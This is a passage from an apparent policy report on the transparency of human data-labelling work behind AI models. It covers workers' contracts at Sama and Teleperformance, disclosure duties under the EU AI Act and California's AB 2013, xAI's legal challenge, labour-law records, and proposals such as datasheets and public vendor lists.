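These documents are strong evidence of what the firms offered, since the firms supplied them. Teleperformance paid its two workers 30,000 and 36,000 shillings a month, or roughly $230 to $280, for weeks of 45 to 48 hours, and could require longer hours. Sama's contracts set a 45-hour week but also let the firm require extra hours whenever "necessary", without extra pay. Both firms offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly pay for reaching targets that the contracts don't state. The contracts can't show how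 many hours people worked or whether they received those bonuses, so the researchers had to rely on workers' accounts. Some workers said that they had met their targets and never received a bonus.

Worker 5's file contains the document most relevant to a model's values. In it, Sama describes the job in customer-service terms and never mentions content moderation, but asks for "cultural awareness of political and social situations" in the relevant market. Sama evidently wanted people who could exercise political judgement. The worker was moderating content rather than ranking a chatbot's answers, so the document doesn't show how much discretion Sama gives the people who label data for AI.

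Access requests have limits as an audit tool. They don't cover general labelling guidelines or the contract between vendor and developer, which aren't a worker's personal data. A worker's own judgements and written explanations might be personal data, and if so, a group of workers could use requests to reconstruct part of a dataset. Vendors would probably refuse on grounds of confidentiality, as the firms in this study did with some requests. The five workers also obtained records of other companies that had processed their data. Those records could help to map a supply chain, but the paper doesn't analyse them.

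The method also leaves out many people. It works only if the firm has a sufficient connection to Europe, and Tighanimine and colleagues doubt that workers without legal support would get past the obstacles. A worker who publishes the documents may be breaking an NDA. The five were unusual in having both expert help and a public record of speaking out, so their success rate is weak evidence of what a typical worker would get.

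A company can also choose to share its contracts. Sama did this for Fairwork, a project that rates employers and found at first that Sama met none of its standards for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama then supplied more evidence and made 24 changes to its policies, which earned it 5 out of 10 in 2023. In the 2024/2025 follow-up, its score fell to 3. Fairwork's review led directly to changes at Sama, which the data requests don't seem to have done, but Sama could decide what to show it.

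### How late the evidence arrives

Outside evidence usually appears some time after the conditions it describes. The survey of American workers had the shortest delay. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results on September 30, about two months after the researchers finished collecting responses.

| Evidence | What it covers | When the public could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of American data workers | April to July 2025 | September 2025 |
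| Transparency Index | Flagship models as of May 2025 | December 2025 |
| Surge AI's leaked safety guidelines | A version from July 2024 | About a year later |
| Data requests to Sama and Teleperformance | Replies up to March 2025 | June 2026 |
| Kenyan moderators' case against Meta | Redundancies announced in January 2023 | No final ruling in 2026 |

A delay of a year or two does more harm to an inquiry into a model's values than to a dispute about pay, where it is tolerable because the company still owes the money. At the rate Apple's contractor Transperfect reported, guidelines would have changed nearly 90 times in the 15 months between the last replies to the data requests and the publication of the results.

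Records can also be deleted during the wait. Teleperformance deletes some of its records within two years of a worker's departure, and lawsuits often take longer than that. Workers who expect a dispute are better off requesting their data before they leave, or soon after.

### Could anyone check a $16 minimum wage?

Anthropic told Rojas that it requires its subcontractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. The other developers' statements in the same article are less specific. OpenAI said it has strict rules on fair pay and acts when subcontractors break them. Google said it has a code of conduct and audits its suppliers regularly, but that GlobalLogic, as the employer, is responsible for its workers' conditions.

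The $15 median in the American survey does not necessarily contradict Anthropic, because the respondents worked for 28 vendors and many were rating Google's products. A worker could provide a counterexample only if they knew that a project was for Anthropic and were willing to say so. A leaked list of pay rates, a payslip from a data request or a payroll that a court had ordered a vendor to produce could also provide one.

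One reliable case of a labeller paid $12 an hour would show that Anthropic's rule had failed at least once. Confirming that every labeller gets $16 is much harder, because it would take a complete list of vendors and subcontractors and a reliable sample of their pay and time records. It would also require a definition of an hour's work. Someone who is paid $16 an hour for 29 hours and spends eight more waiting unpaid for tasks makes $12.54 an hour at the computer, and Anthropic didn't specify in its statement to AFP whether waiting counts.

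## What disclosure laws now require

Outsiders can't check a claim like Anthropic's $16 minimum without the company's cooperation, but a law can compel companies to cooperate. A disclosure requirement obliges a company to give specified information to the public, a regulator or an auditor. Several now cover AI developers, and an imaginary dataset can show how much they reveal about data work.

Suppose a developer orders 60,000 comparisons from a vendor for a chatbot it sells in Europe and California. Workers in Kenya, the Philippines and Spain judge 20,000 each. Outsourcing firms employ the Kenyans and Filipinos, while the Spanish workers are freelancers on the vendor's own platform. The developer wrote the labelling guidelines, and the vendor added some rules.

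| Rule | What becomes visible | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary | That people labelled data for the developer, in a short description | Anyone | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | The dataset's origin, size and main features, and how the developer selected and filtered it | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | The same |
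| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Labelling procedures as well, but only if the data trains a high-risk system | Authorities, from December 2027 at the earliest | The same |
| California's AB 2013 | Source or owner, approximate size, type of label, dates, and whether the developer bought the data | Anyone | $2,500 per violation |
| EU platform work directive | For the Spanish workers: numbers, contract terms, average hours and income | Labour authorities and workers' representatives | Mostly up to each country |
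| EU due diligence directive | Evidence of how a very large developer handled abuses among its suppliers | A national supervisor; the public sees a yearly statement | 3% of worldwide turnover, from July 2029 |

The public would learn that people had judged answers for the developer, but not what their guidelines said or what they earned. The California statement would also give the approximate number of answers judged.

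### The public summary in Europe

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. A provider is the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, so the article's duties fall on the developer, not the vendor. Each provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment.

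The 60,000 comparisons would go in section 2.6, which is for data that fits nowhere else. Its examples include digitised paper documents and datasets that people labelled on the developer's behalf. The developer ticks "yes" and writes a description, but the template doesn't require the vendor's name or the workers' countries, pay or guidelines. The countries could appear in another box, which covers national or demographic features of the training data as a whole, but the developer has to fill it in only if the information is relevant and readily available.

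If the developer had bought a ready-made dataset instead of commissioning one, it would probably report it as a private dataset from a third party. It would then have to name the dataset only if the name was already public, so it would have to confirm a purchase that had leaked but could otherwise keep the purchase secret.

The rules are stricter when feedback comes from an AI model than when it comes from people. A developer that trains on feedback from a model already on the market must name that model and link to its summary, but it doesn't have to name a vendor whose workers gave the same kind of feedback.

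Small datasets also tend not to show up in disclosures because the template measures importance by volume. At about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), 60,000 comparisons come to 60 million tokens, or 0.0006% of a 10-trillion-token training corpus. Developers report total size in three broad ranges, so including the comparisons would not change what they report. A developer must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind used in training. Nvidia's preference dataset, which names its vendors, would usually fall far below that.

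The Commission designed the template with copyright in mind more than labour. It lists other interests the summary should serve, including privacy, consumer protection, research, competition and cultural diversity, but not the rights of the people who made the data. One stated aim is to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data are. That aim would have justified asking for at least a breakdown of raters by country.

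Margoni and King (2026) argue in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the template leaves developers too much choice and may produce "formal transparency without functional verifiability". They want developers to have to show why a fact needs protection, and an authority to review each claim and record the reasons for its decision. Their proposal is modelled on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can't defeat a person's right to their data just by declaring something a trade secret.

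They also argue that trade-secret law fits bounded, structured know-how better than a vast collection of public web pages. This argument helps copyright holders more than people who want to examine data work, because a preference dataset is small, structured and expensive to make, which puts it closer to the know-how the law fits. A review would be more useful for finding out the vendor's name, since the developer would have to explain what harm naming the vendor would do.

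### What the AI Office can demand

Article 53 also requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It exempts many open-source models from this requirement, but not those that pose systemic risks. Open-source developers still have to publish the summary.

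The documentation must contain far more than the public summary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists the data's type and provenance, the number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected them, and any methods for detecting bias. The list covers testing data as well as training data. If data workers wrote test questions for the model, the developer would have to record that in the documentation but could leave it out of the public summary.

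Labelling guidelines may belong in this file too. Developers must describe their key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". An official could reasonably argue that, for a model trained on preferences, the guidelines determine what it is designed to optimise for. The developer might reply that a paragraph about helpfulness and safety is enough. The annex sets only a minimum, which varies with the model's size and risk, and it doesn't mention vendors, workers or pay. For models with systemic risks, developers must also describe alignment and fine-tuning in detail, which strengthens the official's case.

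Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require corrections and impose fines, including for misleading answers. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, which might give an outside auditor access. But the evaluation must be for checking compliance with the AI Act or investigating systemic risks, and a vendor doesn't break the Act by underpaying its workers.

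The authorities keep most of what they learn confidential. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires them to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, request only data that they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. These protections make it easier for a developer to hand over sensitive guidelines, but a researcher who asks to see them two years later may find that the AI Office no longer has them. An official who asked for payslips would probably struggle to show that they were strictly necessary.

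The timing of the duties leaves another gap. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the developer abandoned its chatbot after the workers had finished, Article 53 would never require a record of their work.

### Labelling rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act refers to labelling more directly in its rules for high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, education and credit. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires documentation for these systems to cover the data's provenance and, where relevant, "labelling procedures". It would be hard to defend a description of those procedures that left out the labelling guidelines. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years, much longer than Teleperformance keeps its attendance logs. They must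 also agree in writing with suppliers of components and services on what information those suppliers will provide. Such an agreement could oblige a labelling vendor to pass on its records, a requirement that most subcontracting chains lack.

These rules would cover the imaginary dataset only if the developer used it in a high-risk system, which ordinary chatbots usually aren't. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* (2026).

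Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendment didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The amendment may also help with audits of whose judgements a developer used. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. A chatbot developer might now be able to use it to test whether raters' politics had skewed its data, though the developer would have to show that less sensitive information wouldn't be enough.

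### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The law counts fine-tuning and testing as training, so it covers preference data. The summary has twelve items. The right-hand column shows answers for the imaginary dataset that might satisfy the law.

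| Item | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | "Owned by us" |
| How the data further the system's purpose | "They teach the chatbot which answers people prefer" |
| Number of data points, in general ranges | "10,000 to 100,000" |
| Types of data points or, for labelled data, types of labels | "Preference scores" |
| Any copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | "Possibly" |
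| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | "Bought" |
| Any personal information | "Some prompts may contain it" |
| Any aggregate consumer information | "No" |
| Cleaning or other changes, and their purpose | "We removed low-quality judgements" |
| Period of collection, and whether it continues | "January to March 2026" |
| When the developer first used the data | "April 2026" |
| Any use of synthetic data | "Yes, AI models wrote the answers" |

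These answers reveal a little more than the EU summary would. A reader could see that the developer had bought tens of thousands of human preferences in early 2026, and ask about them. But the first item allows a developer to name an owner instead of a source, so the answer might never name the vendor. The answer about cleaning wouldn't show whether the developer had thrown out careless work or opinions it disliked.

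The law doesn't prescribe a format, so disclosures may not include even this much detail. A developer could describe all its datasets together, which would hide the preferences in a total of several trillion data points. California also required companies to disclose their privacy practices without setting a standard format, and Shen and colleagues cite a description of the resulting disclosures as "functionally useless".

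### xAI's suit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* (2026) lists three constitutional claims: that California is taking xAI's property, that it is compelling speech, and that the law is too vague.

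The trade-secret argument depends on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. If a secret is property and publication destroys it, a law that forces publication may amount to a taking. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide data case, the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but found a possible taking only where the government had promised to keep the data confidential. California made no such promise to xAI. But in 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each brand.

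The strength of xAI's argument may depend on how much detail AB 2013 requires. A cigarette's ingredient list is close to a recipe, but "10,000 to 100,000 preference scores" would help a competitor very little. The argument would be stronger if the law required xAI to publish its guidelines, or perhaps to name an unannounced vendor.

The free-speech argument depends on how courts classify the summary. The government normally needs a very strong reason to make a company say something, but courts are much more lenient when a law requires plain facts about a product, such as a warning or a price. In its appeal brief, California calls the disclosures "classic commercial speech" that will help consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A statement about personal information could plausibly help them choose,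 but it is less obvious that many consumers would pick a chatbot based on when its developer first used a dataset.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge to it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had not shown it was likely to win. AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* (2026) says he did not consider the disclosure duty excessively burdensome. But he was deciding whether to grant emergency relief, and Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he did not rule that the law is constitutional.

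xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its opening brief in May called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California was due to reply by July 15, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) sets out, and the law remains in force during the appeal. Outside groups have also weighed in. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in support of greater transparency, and S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes another from a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups.

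The outcome matters more for future laws on data work than for what AB 2013 reveals. If the judges decide that even a high-level summary takes a company's property, a law requiring developers to publish guidelines or vendor lists would have little chance of surviving in court. If California wins, lawmakers could try a more demanding law, but courts could still strike it down.

### Records that labour law creates

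Labour law provides better evidence about pay, though for fewer workers. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the platform work directive into national law. The directive covers work that a digital platform organises using automated monitoring or decision-making, so it can apply to annotators as well as couriers.

The vendor in the example would have to tell Spanish authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through its platform and on what kind of contract. It would also have to provide its standard terms, the average weekly hours and income of its regular workers, and a list of the intermediaries it uses. Platforms must update this information at least every six months, or once a year if they are small.

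This would allow a rough check on a wage claim. If the regular workers averaged 20 hours and €200 a week, they earned about €10 an hour overall. But some may have earned much less, and the reported hours might leave out unpaid waiting.

Workers and their representatives also have a right to know what the platform monitors and which factors its software uses to assign work, set pay or suspend accounts. A platform that hides this information could be fined up to €20m or 4% of worldwide turnover. No other disclosure required by labour law comes closer to revealing the labelling guidelines. It might show that annotators lose work when they disagree with a reviewer, but not which answers the reviewer preferred.

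The directive applies only to work done in the EU, so it would leave no record of the 40,000 judgements from Kenya and the Philippines. The EU's due diligence directive could cover those judgements. It requires very large companies to look for human-rights abuses among their suppliers, act on what they find and keep the evidence for at least five years. A supervisory authority can examine the evidence, and the companies publish a yearly statement.

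Lawmakers cut that directive back considerably in early 2026. It now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5bn in turnover, and to foreign companies with €1.5bn in turnover within the EU. Companies have until July 2029 to comply. Google and Meta are large enough to be covered, but a smaller developer using the same vendor might not be.

The amended directive also lets a company request information from suppliers with fewer than 5,000 employees only when it can't reasonably get that information another way. Scale AI has about 1,300 full-time staff, so even a client as large as Google might have to look elsewhere before sending it a questionnaire. The limit protects small firms from paperwork, but in data work a small firm is often the one that pays the workers.

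American law requires even less disclosure. California passed a supply-chain disclosure law in 2010, which Shen and colleagues describe as requiring retailers and manufacturers to publish their standards on slavery and trafficking. The law probably would not cover a developer that buys labelled data.

### How far developers comply

The best evidence on compliance concerns the EU's public summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which Mozilla supported, turns the template for these summaries into 242 checks. A summary earns a full mark, half a mark or nothing on each check, and important questions count for more. The marks produce a transparency score, for how clear, complete, consistent and correct the summary is, and a usefulness score, for how easily people can find and understand it.

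In January 2026, the researchers looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then widened the search and found four from other developers. They also assessed a Microsoft document that resembled the template but didn't claim to follow it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
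| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft answered one question about its data sources with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information." The low score is unsurprising, but it may be a little unfair if Microsoft didn't intend the document as the summary the law requires.

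In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers suggest that the leading companies were exploiting a gap in enforcement. The duty to publish began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't punish anyone until a year later. They reject the idea that the task is too hard, since small open-source teams had managed it. Those teams had much less to hide, though, and lack of time doesn't explain why a company with thousands of employees would fall behind them. OpenAI has since published its summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

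A developer can get a good grade without revealing much about data work. The researchers scored section 2.6 together with synthetic data, and their checks mostly measure how well a summary follows the template. Bria AI did well partly because it used only licensed data, for which the template requires few details. The developer in the example could probably score well without mentioning Kenya, the Philippines or Spain.

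The scores are less certain than the percentages make them seem. One researcher graded each summary, and another reviewed the grades with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but two people grading separately might have. A similar survey of AB 2013 disclosures would be harder because they have no standard format, and so no common list of items to check.

### From disclosure to better practice

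Shen and colleagues identify three reasons why data-transparency laws may not achieve their aims. The first is the specification gap, a mismatch between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. They list the kinds of information that describe a data supply chain and note which existing laws require each one. AB 2013 and the AI Act cover how developers collect data, and AB 2013 also covers licensing. They list no law that covers vendors, contracts or data workers.

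"Gap" is perhaps too harsh a word for the lack of disclosure rules on pay and working conditions, because legislators weren't trying to cover them. Shen and colleagues themselves treat the protection of data workers as a future aim of AI transparency law. The criticism is fairer on the diversity of training data. The Commission says it wants companies to be able to assess that diversity, but it doesn't require information about who supplied the judgements.

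Disclosure laws lack a reliable way to make companies publish accurate information, especially in California. The state's AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to an agency or provide for audits. The attorney general can probably use California's Unfair Competition Law to enforce it, but would need time, money and technical staff. Private plaintiffs must show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and even then they can seek only restitution or a court order.

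The penalties also differ greatly. A developer with $20bn in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $600m under the AI Act. If it left out all twelve items in California and a court counted each as one violation, it would owe $30,000. Courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people affected, which would make the total much larger, but nobody knows how they would count here. Honest disclosure can also invite more expensive lawsuits. Shen and colleagues make this point about copyright, and it applies to labour too, because a developer that publishes details of its control over data workers may help them argue that it employs them.

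Supporters of AI disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels on food, a comparison that Shen and colleagues think should worry them. In 1994, random samples showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. US regulators nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers have no federal right to sue, though competitors can, as the juice company POM Wonderful did when it sued Coca-Cola over a drink labelled as pomegranate.

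Data work would be harder to police than food in at least two ways. No test of a chatbot can measure what its annotators earned, whereas a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a bottle of juice. AI developers are also less likely than food companies to sue their competitors, since they often share a vendor and would not want a court to examine its contracts. The AI Office has more power than American food regulators had, but the Commission says it will not check individual works when it supervises the summaries. The office could compare a summary with the confidential documentation, which might catch a developer that left out a dataset but not one whose vendor had given it false records.

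The impact gap arises when accurate information doesn't change what companies do. Disclosure works through consumers only if they understand it and can switch to an alternative. American home buyers can receive as many as 50 disclosure forms, but predatory lending continues. A chatbot user who cared about annotators' pay would have trouble finding an alternative if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all bought from Mercor. Journalists, unions and labour inspectors could make better use of the information because they can pressure a vendor without persuading anyone to switch chatbots.

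Companies may also respond by changing the disclosure instead of the practice. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, partly because over-reporting it was less risky for manufacturers than leaving it out. A developer that had to name its data workers' countries could similarly list every country where its vendors recruit. The list would be accurate, but a labour inspector in Nairobi would still not know whether anyone there had worked on the model.

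## Proposals for tracing data work and the objections to them

To find out whether anyone in Nairobi worked on a particular model, a labour inspector there needs a record that connects the model to a vendor and the vendor to the people it paid. Someone investigating the source of the model's political leanings also needs the workers' guidelines. Most proposals for tracing data work would create part of this record or let workers talk about what belongs in it.

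| Proposal | What it records | Who records it | Who sees it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset forms | Annotators' backgrounds, pay and instructions | The dataset's creators | Usually anyone | Usually nobody |
| Bills of materials for AI | The datasets, models and software in a system | The developer or seller | Customers, sometimes the public | Software can check the format |
| Purchasing guidance | Pay, subcontractors and safeguards | The developer | Mostly the developer | The developer's own staff or auditors |
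| Vendor lists | Names and locations of vendors | The developer | Anyone | Workers, unions and journalists |
| Published guidelines | Rules and worked examples | The developer and its vendors | Anyone | Workers who remember the originals |
| Confidential register | All of the above, plus coded judgements and payroll | The developer and every vendor | Regulators and accredited auditors | The same people |
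| Narrower NDAs | Nothing new, but workers may speak | Nobody | Whomever the workers tell | Courts, if there is a dispute |

### Forms that ask who the annotators were

The best-known form is the datasheet, named after the sheets that accompany electronic components. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) ask a dataset's creators who collected the data, such as students or crowdworkers, and how much those people earned. The creators answer by hand, because the main purpose is to make them think about their choices. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet isn't meant to track provenance or prove what a dataset contains.

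Data statements give more detail about who the annotators were. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) suggest in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* that creators include details such as the annotators' ages, first languages and relevant training. They want the same details about the people who wrote the guidelines, whom most accounts of data work leave out. They also recommend publishing the statement even when the data are proprietary. When one dataset builds on another, the statement describes only the immediate source and links to that source's own statement. This would suit a subcontracting chain, since each company would document only its own part, but outsiders could not follow the links past a missing statement.

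*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is probably the form that best fits commercial data work. Its questions cover the precise instructions, the platform, the pay, how individual answers became final labels and whether workers can later withdraw their data. They also cover which perspectives would be harmful to include and how the dataset's creators screened them out. In the paper's invented example, the creators reject anyone who fails to mark obviously toxic tweets as toxic. An honest answer from xAI to the screening question would have settled whether it filtered out left-leaning tutors.

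Newer schemes also cover the supply chain. *TEDI* (2025) includes indicators for whether a dataset's documentation mentions a process for reviewing vendors and holding them accountable, a maximum working day, and a way for workers to appeal unfair decisions. The schema in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) records whether a person or a model annotated the data, and whether the guidelines contained instructions, rubrics, and examples.

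### Academic papers leave out guidelines too

Academic researchers have fewer trade secrets than companies and usually want others to be able to repeat their work. Their papers therefore give some idea of how well documentation works when commercial secrecy isn't the main obstacle.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, which described 2,667 annotation tasks. A Google model extracted the details and, on a test set of 72 tasks, matched the researchers' agreed answers about as closely as two people matched each other. The papers explained how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of tasks, but they released the guidelines for only 34.1% and mentioned training for 18.7%. These figures may overstate how much papers usually disclose, because the study searched for papers that emphasise human annotation.

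In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist covering data, annotation and ethics. Reporting had been improving since 2018. It rose modestly in 2022 and then improved more slowly than before, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist had a substantial immediate effect. They did not compare these conferences with similar ones that had no checklist, so reporting might have levelled off sooner without the checklist.

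Trade secrets can't be the only reason that guidelines stay unpublished, then. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, say few people have adopted tools like CrowdWorkSheets, partly because no formal system of accountability requires them. (This comes from their review of earlier research, rather than from their own interviews with 23 people who design tasks for crowdworkers.)

Datasheet templates can also omit questions because dataset publishers rarely answer them. For this reason, *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) dropped the question about who collected the data and how much they earned when it simplified the datasheet for experts who describe other people's translation datasets.

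### Bills of materials that software can read

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so that customers can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends minimum contents for such a list for AI systems. One group of entries identifies datasets and records their provenance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the recommended contents to change as AI develops.

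A company could fit that description by naming a file and its supplier. This would help a customer trace tampered data, but not find out who made the judgements. To cover data work, each dataset entry would also need to list the subcontractors, the guideline version and the number of workers.

A format called Croissant RAI has more suitable fields, including ones for the annotation platform, the type of workforce, annotators' demographics, the guidelines and any AI tools that did the labelling. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requires people who submit datasets to provide metadata in this format. They can upload their file to NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* to see which fields are missing.

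Software can detect an empty field but can't verify a claim such as "200 registered nurses". Checking for completeness is cheap, though. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €8,300 using a model to extract details of 2,667 tasks, or roughly €3 per task. Having people do the same for the 72 test tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €88 per task. A regulator could afford to check thousands of records with a model and still spend most of its budget on checking payslips and conducting interviews.

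### What AI vendors told American cities

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies write when a customer asks them to describe their own systems. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks companies that want to sell them AI to fill in a form called the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions. The paper draws on 39 completed FactSheets and on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored the FactSheet answers on a three-point scale and then settled their disagreements.

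Vendors described what their products were for much better than how they had made them. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for intended use and its limits. For training data, 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle score and 7 a higher one. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". More than half reported no performance results. The coalition mainly reviews the forms for completeness, so these answers could pass.

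The interviews suggest several reasons. Some vendors treated the form as advertising, which is understandable because the coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry. They also worried that competitors could use public-records laws to obtain anything a vendor told a government. Others had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it.

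These vendors sell AI products to cities and aren't in the business of data work. Those interviewed worked for companies with at most 200 people, so the results may not carry over to OpenAI or Scale AI. But a large developer has the same reasons to be vague, and more competitors would read its answers.

Kuehnert and colleagues still see some use in the forms. One agency got fuller answers from a vendor that trusted it not to use them as a "gotcha", and even a vague answer gives a buyer something to ask about. They recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation, and relying on independent audits, pilots and tests to judge quality. Some of the 39 FactSheets were not public, and comparing them with the public ones would be an easy way to test whether vendors reveal more in private.

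### Purchasing rules and vendor lists

A developer can get answers that a city can't, because it can refuse to buy the data work. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society, published guidelines in 2022 for companies that buy "data enrichment", its term for data work. Under the guidelines, the buyer should pay workers above the local living wage, run a pilot first, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions and keep a channel open for their questions. Runyon (2025), in *Human Layer of AI*, draws on a human-rights consultant to describe a more demanding version, in which the buyer finds out how many companies stand between it and the workers, documents protections at every level and checks whether its own deadlines and prices are causing problems.

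This would produce much of the record that subcontracting usually scatters. But the buyer would hold that record, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had followed the guidelines carefully or just said it had. The fix is to write the duties into contracts that an outside auditor can read, and to share the costs. Runyon wants buyers' budgets to include money for audits, which would also answer the complaint that small outsourcing firms can't afford them.

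A public list of vendors requires much less paperwork. The developer would name each vendor and subcontractor and give the city and dates of the work. Workers, unions and journalists could then report anything missing. Developers object that naming a vendor reveals their plans. This objection is reasonable for a recent contract but much weaker once the model is on sale and anyone can test it, so a developer could publish the list at launch.

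### Clothing, minerals and California's supply chains

Clothing companies made the same objection. Nike and Levi Strauss treated the names of their factories as commercially sensitive until 2005, when both began to publish them. Nike still publishes its list about two decades later, so the harm from rivals reading it must be tolerable. Other companies followed slowly. Human Rights Watch and its partners asked 72 clothing and footwear companies to adopt a common standard for such lists, and reported in 2017 that 17 had fully committed. By 2023, 52% of the 250 large brands surveyed by the campaign group Fashion Revolution named their first-tier factories.

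These figures count lists and don't measure working conditions. Publishing was also voluntary, so the companies with the most to lose may be the ones that still don't publish. A list does let a union tell a brand about a problem in one of the brand's factories, and a list of data vendors would work the same way. The main difference is that an inspector can visit a garment factory, while many data workers work at home and a vendor's office may contain only its managers.

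US rules on conflict minerals go further down the chain. Since 2014, companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold have had to report whether these minerals came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or a neighbouring country. The management researchers Yong Kim and Gerald Davis analysed more than 1,300 of the first reports and found that about 80% of the companies couldn't determine where their minerals came from. Only 1% could say with certainty that their products were free of conflict minerals. The US Government Accountability Office estimated from random samples of the reports that the share of companies able to say whether their minerals came from the region rose from 30% in 2014 to 49% in 2015. The share changed much less over the next few years.

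Data work should be easier to trace than minerals, if companies start before they merge the batches. A vendor merges batches from many firms, much as a smelter mixes ore from many mines, but the vendor can attach a code to every judgement for almost nothing, which nobody can do for each gram of tin. The minerals rule also led some buyers to avoid Congo altogether, so miners with no connection to armed groups lost their income. A developer embarrassed by its Kenyan pay rates could likewise move the work to another country instead of raising them.

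Research on California's 2010 supply-chain law on slavery and trafficking is mixed. A study of 105 retailers by Rachel Birkey and colleagues found that most complied but that their statements were more symbolic than substantive. Guoman She, an accounting researcher, later found that companies covered by the law did more to check their suppliers, and that the suppliers' human-rights records improved. These findings could both be right, because writing even a bland statement may force a company to find out what it does, and campaigners can use the statement. But campaigners already knew many of the factories, which gave them an advantage over people trying to trace data work.

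### Publishing guidelines without helping cheats

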